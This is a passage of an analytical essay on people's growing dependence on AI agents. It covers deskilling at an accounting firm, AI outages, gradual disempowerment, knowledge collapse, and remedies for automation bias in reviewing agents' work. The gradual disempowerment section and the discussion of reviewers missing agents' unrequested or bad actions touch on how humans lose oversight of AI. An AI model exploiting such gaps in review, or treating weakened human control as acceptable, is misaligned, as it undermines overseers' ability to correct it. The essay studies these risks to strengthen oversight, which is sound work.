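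The work concerned fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. Accounting rules and tax rules in the firm's country often allow different amounts of depreciation, and accountants have to track the difference. If they don't, the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated the depreciation and produced finished tax reports. The software rarely made mistakes and could explain its calculations. The firm also appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others. Managers encouraged the rest to attend but did not require it, and never assessed their skills.

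The accountants gradually stopped following the work. They rarely opened the explanations, and they sent reports to the tax office without checking them. When the office had questions, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested replies. Two accountants who joined at about the time the firm adopted the software never learned to handle the harder cases (never-skilling), and a colleague with long experience became unsure how to do the task (deskilling).

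In 2015 senior managers replaced the software and the main accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers had not realised how much the old software did. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The one person responsible for keeping up the team's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants had not known that this was necessary or that the old software had been doing it. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's supplier to correct the reports.

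The firm did recover. The accountants worked out the old method from saved records, studied the regulations and wrote manuals, and managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

This account comes mostly from 25 interviews, and nobody tested the accountants before and after. But the errors in the reports are better evidence of lost capacity than the accountants' opinions of their own skill. The errors don't show that the firm was wrong to buy the software. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers it highly beneficial, and seven years of quick, accurate reports may have been worth two difficult years. The firm made a bigger mistake by removing the software without finding out what it did.

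### What happens when a service suddenly stops

Most interruptions are much shorter. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, which let economists compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that result. It covered more than 36,000 programmers instead of 8,000 and found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems.

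Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers from eight weeks before the ChatGPT block to four weeks after it. They found that losing access lowered output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%.

Neither result shows what would happen if programmers lost AI altogether. Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, and many could bypass the block. Chatbots in 2023 also did far less of a programmer's work than agents do now.

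Investors reacted more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than others during the block. Four weeks without one product could hardly have done that much damage, so investors probably feared longer or wider restrictions.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of AI outages in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was equally low two days later and about normal or higher on the third day after the outage. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so developers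 had not fully caught up.

Existing programs kept trading throughout the outage. Their developers apparently used AI to write them, but the programs did not need it to run. An agent that calls a language model at every step would have stopped immediately. An organisation is therefore less exposed to an outage if it uses agents to build its procedures than if it uses them to carry out those procedures.

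In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to give them up for four days. They underestimated how long their work would take. Some postponed tasks or accepted lower standards, and one adjusted her schedule and worked overtime. The participants had got out of the habit of asking colleagues for help, though two found colleagues more helpful than the models.

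Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had lost skill. This is plausible for the missed schedules, but all the participants also said that AI had impeded their skills. One had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The study did not measure performance, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from lost skill.

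An interruption of a few hours shows little about whether people have a lasting inability to work without agents, because they can wait. An office with highly skilled staff may stop work until the service returns because waiting is cheaper than working by hand. The accounting firm could not wait, and its problem appeared only months later.

| Event | How long the service was missing | Effect | What ended it |
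|---|---|---|---|
| AI outage, in Wu's estimates | Eight hours | A third fewer addresses released trading programs that day | The service returned |
| Italy's block | About four weeks | Programmers' output fell by 6.4% | The service returned |
| Removal of the accounting software | Permanently | Errors in clients' accounts | Consultants and about two years of relearning |

### Whether competition forces delegation

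Besides speed and complexity, the argument that people will permanently lose control of important decisions relies on competition forcing them to delegate.

Finance provides some evidence that competition rewards using AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5% a year higher than those that did not. Other types of fund gained nothing significant, so competition gave them little reason to adopt it. The hedge funds' advantage also came partly from employees who knew how to use AI. These findings do not show that competition rewards removing people from decisions.

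Wu's trading data suggest that other advantages can matter more than cheap software. Between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of addresses making arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences, roughly quadrupled. The 50 busiest addresses still made half of these trades. In a strategy that requires seeing other people's orders early, the 50 busiest made 98% of the trades, and the number of competitors fell. The blockchain does not record who used AI. AI may have helped newcomers write programs, but it could not give them capital or privileged access.

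People can also feel forced to delegate even when nobody has shown that delegating helps. One of Oh and colleagues' participants said that anyone who avoided language models was "the only one losing out", and another participant's professor told him to do his paperwork with one. A norm like this can spread through an office before anyone compares results.

Competition probably puts more pressure on backup skills than on the decision to delegate. Suppose a firm spends £20,000 a year to keep its staff in practice. Each year there is a one in 20 chance of a failure that would cost an unprepared firm £300,000. The expected loss is £15,000 a year, so the firm saves money on average by letting the skill go. This calculation leaves out clients' losses and assumes that the firm could hire help, which would be difficult if every firm had let the skill go and the same failure hit them all at once.

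### Whether delegation can be reversed

The accounting firm lost a skill and rebuilt most of what it needed, which shows that people can sometimes take back control after handing it over. The US Naval Academy similarly resumed teaching celestial navigation. But the firm recovered only because people elsewhere still understood the task, records showed how the software had done it, and there was enough time to relearn it.

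An organisation may lack outside experts, a written procedure or time to retrain. If every accounting firm had used the same software for 40 years, the only experts might have worked for its supplier. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that lost skill strengthens a supplier's bargaining position, as Emerson's account of dependence would predict. If an agent had learned its method from examples, there might have been no written procedure to recover. An electricity company whose control system failed could not spend two years retraining staff.

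People could withdraw agents from one task at a time and train replacements first, rather than turn every machine off on one day, which might well be disastrous, as the passage that Joy reprinted warned. Whether they could afford this will depend on the task. Planning does not solve the case in which those with the power to reverse course do not want to and everyone else has lost the means to make them.

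### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could reach that point without any AI seizing power. Their argument concerns people's collective influence over the economy, the state and culture, and runs roughly as follows:

1. These systems serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
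2. As AI takes over this work, companies and governments can neglect people at less cost to themselves.
3. Formal powers such as voting and consumer choice weaken too, because people have less income and less understanding of what institutions do.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can, for example, use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
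5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently through a series of steps that each seemed sensible.

The first two steps are plausible. Some governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have paid little attention to their citizens. Norway has remained democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on the institutions a country has before it stops needing its people's work.

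It is less certain that weaker bargaining power would lead to permanent powerlessness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence because they vote. A defender of the powerlessness argument could reply that pensioners benefit from living among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that if nobody's work were needed, no such group would have the leverage to protect everyone else.

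*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because a gradual loss gives people time to notice and object, and a financial crisis, a serious accident or an election could slow development. But an interruption would only postpone the outcome unless people used it to strengthen their position.

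Another objection is that people will have agents too, and could use them to keep track of legislation, organise and defend their interests. This helps only if their agents are loyal to them and roughly as capable as those of the companies and governments they oppose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that societies can avoid this outcome by limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's, though this would take international coordination and extensive regulation. The paper identifies a real way people could lose power, but it does not establish how likely this is.

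### How shared knowledge could collapse

A society could also become dependent on agents if it stopped producing the knowledge it needs to make decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this mathematically, distinguishing general knowledge from knowledge of a person's own situation. A good investment decision, for example, requires knowing both how shares and bonds work and how much risk the investor can afford.

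Someone who studies investment learns about the subject in general and about her own situation. She also adds a little to the general knowledge that other people can use, for instance by discussing what she learns or writing it down. But she studies for her own benefit and does not consider theirs. If an agent gives her good advice about her own situation, she has less reason to study, and the community loses her contribution. The advice improves her decision today but may make everyone's later decisions worse.

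A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to collapse. Let general knowledge run from 0 to 100, and suppose that a fifth of it goes out of date each year. If people study, they add 20 points a year. They study only if the benefit is at least 30:

benefit of studying = general knowledge × (1 − accuracy of agents)

| Accuracy of agents | General knowledge needed for people to keep studying |
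|---|---|
| 0 (no agents) | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 120 |

With an agent accuracy of 0.5, a community that starts with 100 points of knowledge stays there, because it both loses and gains 20 points a year. If a shock reduces its knowledge to 50, studying is no longer worthwhile and knowledge falls towards zero. With an accuracy of 0.75, even a community that starts at 100 stops studying. In the full model, more accurate agents also make collapse more likely, and beyond a certain accuracy collapse happens from any starting point.

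The model also supports an unusual policy, which the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In the same example, if the community at 50 gave up agents for a year, people would study again and knowledge would rise to 60. Agents with an accuracy of 0.5 could then return without stopping the recovery. But the cap would mean deliberately giving people worse advice. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better sharing of what people learn also makes collapse less likely, and always leaves people better off.

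The result depends on several assumptions. People must study much less when agents improve. They must also be unable to fully separate learning about the world from learning about their own situation, because otherwise they could leave the second to agents and continue with the first. Finally, AI must not fully replace people as a source of general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI produces some new knowledge itself, the collapse is only partial. Progress in AI is most likely to undermine this last assumption, because AI already makes discoveries in some fields. The assumption is more likely to hold for knowledge that comes from practical experience, such as how a new tax rule works in small firms.

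In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts, with no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and enthusiasts who study whether or not it has a practical benefit. In the simple version above, if a fifth of people always studied, they would add four points a year and knowledge would settle at 20 instead of zero, which is still a severe decline. It could settle higher if the enthusiasts also taught others.

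Evidence from online communities is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia pages that ChatGPT can easily replace. But Bonabi and colleagues found that when Italian programmers regained access to ChatGPT, activities such as reviewing each other's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%. Neither finding measures how much a community knows. People may have moved some of their exchanges from public question sites to the projects they were working on.

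### Where the next experts will come from

Firms that hire fewer beginners may also stop producing experts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level tasks and novices lose the chance to learn from experts at work. This can reduce long-term growth. Each firm saves money, but all of them later have fewer experienced people to hire.

Two American studies from 2025 found signs of such a change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not,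 mostly because of slower hiring rather than dismissals.

The second study comes closer to showing that firms using AI hire fewer juniors, because it compares adopters with other firms. But firms choose whether to adopt, and adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Many technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations. This is evidence against a large general effect at that time, but weaker evidence about young people looking for a first job. All three studies largely predate the wide use of agents.

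A lasting fall in junior hiring would not prove that experts will run short. Beginners might train at other firms, learn faster with AI or go into work where society needs them more, and firms might need fewer experts. The danger is that a shortage would take years to appear. If it takes ten years to train a senior engineer, a firm that stops hiring beginners today can keep promoting people it has already hired for most of a decade. Once it runs short, it will need ten years to train replacements, unless it can hire them from elsewhere or agents can do the senior work too.

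### Electricity and specialists

People already depend on services they could not provide for themselves, such as electricity and surgery, and most are better off for it. Safeguards make this dependence less risky. Hospitals keep backup generators, technical standards let one power station replace another, and patients can seek a second opinion. On this view, agents are one more useful service, and people should make the supply reliable instead of trying to manage without it.

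Stock trading allows a rough comparison between dependence on ChatGPT and dependence on electricity. Singapore Management University reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages, and *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by private investors fell by 5.6%. Earlier research found a fall of 3–7% on the first full day of power cuts that affected 0.5% of American customers. Because so few customers lost power, these figures do not show that ChatGPT is more important than electricity, but they do suggest that some investors treat it as part of their basic equipment.

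Backup suppliers can help with agents as they do with power. If two services are each down 2% of the time, independently, a firm that relies on one loses service for 175 hours a year, while a firm that can use either loses it for about three and a half. But if a quarter of each service's downtime comes from a cloud company they share, the firm with two services loses both for at least 44 hours. Shared failures are a realistic concern, because cloud provider problems caused 27% of the outages in Wu's register for which AI companies gave a cause, though 95% of the companies' reports gave none.

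Changing agents is also harder than changing electricity suppliers, because an agent may hold years of instructions, permissions and records that another agent cannot read. Common standards could make switching easier, as standard plugs and voltages did for electricity.

Specialists resemble agents more closely, because they make judgements for other people. But a profession normally trains its own successors, and its members have learned from different teachers and cases. Agents do not retire, so there is less reason to train successors, but millions of people may use the same model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one part of what people need to know.

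The greatest difference from electricity is that an agent's bad decision may not look like a failure, whereas everyone notices a power cut. The accounting firm's clients received balance sheets for months before anyone saw that figures were missing. A second agent might not have caught the omission, because if both had learned from the same flawed examples, they could have left out the same figures. The firm might then have taken their agreement as proof that the accounts were right.

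## Whether design, training and rules can preserve judgement and skill

If two agents can leave out the same figures, a person still has to be able to judge the accounts. People may lose this ability only because of how companies build agents and how people use them, in which case the loss is avoidable. The Turkish school experiment offers some support for this view, since pupils with the guided tutor did no worse on the exam than pupils without AI. But the remedies also have to work for people who supervise agents, and be practical enough that people will use them.

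Mitchell and colleagues sorted the possible remedies into six groups but did not test any of them. Most of the evidence comes from older automation or from systems that only give advice.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own view first; answering questions before approving | Experiments with advice, and with plans that no agent carried out |
| Design of decisions | Automated checks; rules set in advance; fewer and larger approvals | Tests with agents for the first two; larger approvals are a proposal |
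| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors; records of how long reviews take | Tests with agents have measured attention, not whether monitoring improves it |
| Training and exercises | Lessons in spotting errors; regular work without AI | Experiments with advice for lessons; unaided work is a proposal for agents |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation | A simulated flight for rotation; a proposal for agents |
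| Roles | Choosing competent reviewers and rewarding careful review | A proposal for agents |

### Answering before seeing the machine's view

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that interrupt quick acceptance of a machine's suggestion and give people a reason to think. One such design is to have people answer before they see the suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an influential early test of forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used a forcing design, which required them to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

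| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy did not measurably change. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing therefore led them to reject some good advice as well as some bad, which is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. The three forcing designs had similar effects, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

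Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They failed particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same problem. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that were fully correct, including the substitute, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the difference may be small.

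A forcing exercise can also feel useful without working. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a written case with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. No AI was involved. The physicians believed the exercise helped, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

The main drawback is time. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, a 30-second wait each time adds up to 50 minutes. A user also cannot work out their own version of every step in a long task. They could more easily list the files the agent should need to change, and then compare this list with its plan.

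### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a situation closer to supervising an agent. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

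None of the three groups that answered questions accepted faulty work measurably less often than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance, but these did measurably better only than the what-if questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who had answered the assumptions questions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group.

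The experiment therefore gives companies little reason to add such questions to their agents. Interviews with 12 other people suggest a possible benefit, since the questions led some of them to read plan steps they had skipped. But no agent carried out the plans, so the experiment cannot show whether people who had thought about a plan would notice when an agent departed from it.

### Why explanations can make people less careful

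An explanation should help people see where a machine's reasoning went wrong, but checking it takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead form a general impression of the machine's competence, and count the mere presence of an explanation in its favour. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an explanation may not match how the system reached its answer, so that needs checking too.

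Explanations help more when they make an agent's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If an agent says it has found the cheapest television, links to each seller's price let the buyer check the claim in a minute. Three paragraphs on the agent's search method would not help her check it, because they give her no prices to compare.

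Some designers leave out part of the explanation so that people have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. However, *AI Watchdog* reports that showing people part of a solution worked better than giving no explanation but less well than showing them the whole solution.

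For agents, dividing the work into pieces that people can check and change may be more promising. *AI Watchdog* describes a data analysis system that displayed its goals and assumptions as separate items that users could edit, and users became better at checking and steering its work. Such a display takes more effort to build than a written explanation, and users still have to read the items.

### Fewer and larger approvals

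Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. People would have fewer interruptions and could judge related actions by their common purpose. A command to delete a folder, for example, is easier to assess next to the command that copied its contents elsewhere.

There is only indirect evidence that people judge an agent's requests for approval more carefully when the requests are fewer and larger. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests that they think harder about larger questions. But in Yan's test, people who received fewer requests were more likely to approve actions they hadn't asked for, so reducing the number of requests may not be enough.

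Approving more actions at once also makes each careless approval riskier. A user who spends ten seconds on each of 60 requests, or 100 seconds on each of six batches of ten, takes ten minutes either way. But one lapse of attention lets through one action in the first case and ten in the second. If users see the work only after the agent has done it, it is too late to stop a payment or an email, so the software would have to hold these for separate approval.

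Another safeguard, described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, is to arrange the work so that a wrong suggestion cannot trigger a serious action by itself. For example, a payment might require an invoice that the agent did not write. This limits the harm even when the reviewer is tired. But like the automated check in Claude Code, it makes the outcome safer without making anyone better at judging the agent's work.

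### Regular work without the agent

Unaided practice is the most direct way to keep a skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar practice for people who supervise agents, partly so that an organisation always has somebody who understands the work.

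Practice has to cover the right skill. The airline pilots in Casner's study struggled more with navigation than with flying by hand, so flying by hand while the computer still chose the route would have helped them little. An accountant who supervises an agent would probably gain more from judging a few budgets unaided than from typing figures into a spreadsheet.

Research on forgetting suggests that such practice should work, but it doesn't show how much people need. Doctors in both the Polish and the Japanese colonoscopy studies kept doing some examinations without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell only in Poland.

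*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes testing clinicians periodically with the AI switched off. Its central hypothesis is that doctors who do more of the thinking while using AI will do better on these tests. If so, doctors might need less separate practice, and hospitals could concentrate on how they use AI in ordinary cases. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

### What 5% of a team's time would have to achieve

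Suppose ten people review an agent's work, and each works 1,600 hours a year. If they spend 5% of that time working without the agent, the firm gives up 800 hours of review. At £50 an hour, this costs £40,000.

The agent produces 20,000 pieces of work a year, of which 400 contain an error. The reviewers miss 40% of these errors, or 160, and each one they miss costs the firm £1,000. The practice pays for itself if it reduces missed errors by a quarter:

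reduction needed = cost of practice / (missed errors × cost of each) = 40,000 / (160 × 1,000) = 25%

The reviewers would then miss 120 errors instead of 160, or 30% of the total instead of 40%. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Situation | Net cost of practice | Errors missed before | Cost of each | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £40,000 | 160 | £1,000 | 25% |
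| Unaided work is half as valuable as review | £20,000 | 160 | £1,000 | 12.5% |
| Agent makes a quarter as many errors | £40,000 | 40 | £1,000 | 100% |
| Fewer errors, but each is more serious | £40,000 | 40 | £10,000 | 10% |

The second row may be the most realistic, because people who do real work without the agent still produce something. The third row shows how better agents weaken the financial case for practice. With only 40 missed errors, the reviewers would have to catch all of them for the firm to break even.

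Practice may also prepare the firm for losing the agent. In the earlier example, an unprepared firm had an expected loss of £15,000 a year from losing it. If practice also prevented that loss, the team in the original example would need to miss only 25 fewer errors, a reduction of about 16%.

Whether practice can reduce missed errors by this much is unknown. The forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment reduced wrong answers by about a fifth when the AI was wrong, but that experiment used a different remedy and a different task. The firm could test this by planting errors in the agent's work. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 30%, it would need about 360 planted errors with the practice and another 360 without it, which is feasible for a team of ten but not for a single reviewer.

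### Rotation and planted errors

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It can restore attention within a day and preserve skill over years. In a 1996 experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy asked people to supervise an automated engine monitor during a simulated flight. After taking over the monitoring for ten minutes, people caught more of the automation's failures than those who had only watched.

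Ten minutes is a short time, but taking over a software agent's work is harder than taking over the monitoring of an engine gauge. Someone who joins a coding task halfway through must first learn what the agent has done. It may be easier for a reviewer to do every tenth task alone from start to finish. If colleagues rotate instead, a newcomer may also not know enough about the work to notice what is wrong.

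Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which tests the screeners and gives them something to find. A firm could similarly plant errors in an agent's work. People caught more of an agent's bad actions in the tests where such actions were common, so planting some might keep reviewers alert, though Anthropic's test did not examine this.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. A few errors are not enough, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could easily have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

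Reviewers may also object to the surveillance, with good reason if their pay depends on the results. They could raise their scores by flagging anything unusual, which would waste time and hide how well they judge ordinary work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes keeping records meant for a doctor's learning separate from assessments of the doctor, because doctors might hide their doubts if the same records were used for both. A firm could similarly show each reviewer her own results and give managers only the team's combined results.

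### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses people for jobs or loans. Most shopping and coding agents fall outside this category. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of "automation bias".

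These rules do not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, with only one published by October 2026. Organisations already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

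A legal duty to oversee a machine does not give people the ability to do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably provide the protection that such policies expect. On this view, the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting suppliers and policymakers escape responsibility for the results.

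Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make the narrower objection that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias on suppliers, although the organisations that use the system control many causes of that bias, such as a heavy workload. Those organisations must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty should include helping overseers to resist automation bias. They also fear that suppliers will treat their own duty as a requirement to print a warning.

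Warnings may help somewhat. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of an AI's biases on people's decisions. But even after learning about this kind of error, the students in Skitka's study still missed what their machine failed to flag, so awareness probably protects people only partly.

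It would also be hard to prove that a firm had broken the rule. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision seldom shows bias, and that people may disagree about what the right decision was. In their example, hiring software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the supplier's fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the software, or may have looked at the candidates and judged the choice fair. Experts could look for signs of inattention, such as decisions made within seconds of each other.

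These objections are good reasons not to count an overseer's presence as a safeguard in itself. They are weaker reasons to have no rule, because good oversight depends on staffing, time and training, which employers control and a law can require them to provide. A regulator could ask for a team's record of catching planted errors, which is better evidence of ability than a training certificate.

### Who would choose to think harder

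Even remedies that work may fail if people avoid them. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, but this correlation does not show that people reject forcing designs. Asked to rate on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 and the ordinary explanations 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they found the forcing designs more complex.

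People may even welcome extra work that does not help them. Ghosh and colleagues' participants rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either set alone, although the combination did not measurably reduce overreliance. Claude's users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a design, whether people prefer the easier or the harder one.

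Firms have a clearer reason to avoid friction, because they can measure speed every week while a loss of judgement may take years to appear. The company that asked its engineers to double their output set no matching target for review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and assigning oversight to someone who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved. Such a reviewer may be too cautious, though, because delays do not harm her.

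A firm that pays for unaided practice has higher costs than a competitor that does not. Airlines partly avoid this problem because regulators require every airline's pilots to pass regular simulator checks. Professional bodies for accountants or engineers could adopt a similar rule, but someone would first have to show which kind of practice works.

No such rule would cover a household that uses an agent to shop. If the agent picks a television, the person who approves the purchase is also the one who wants it, and nobody else will check whether she can still choose one herself. She could ask the agent for an unranked list of options and make her own choice before seeing its recommendation. This would take her a few minutes, and the company that supplies the agent has little reason to suggest doing so if it earns a fee from each sale.
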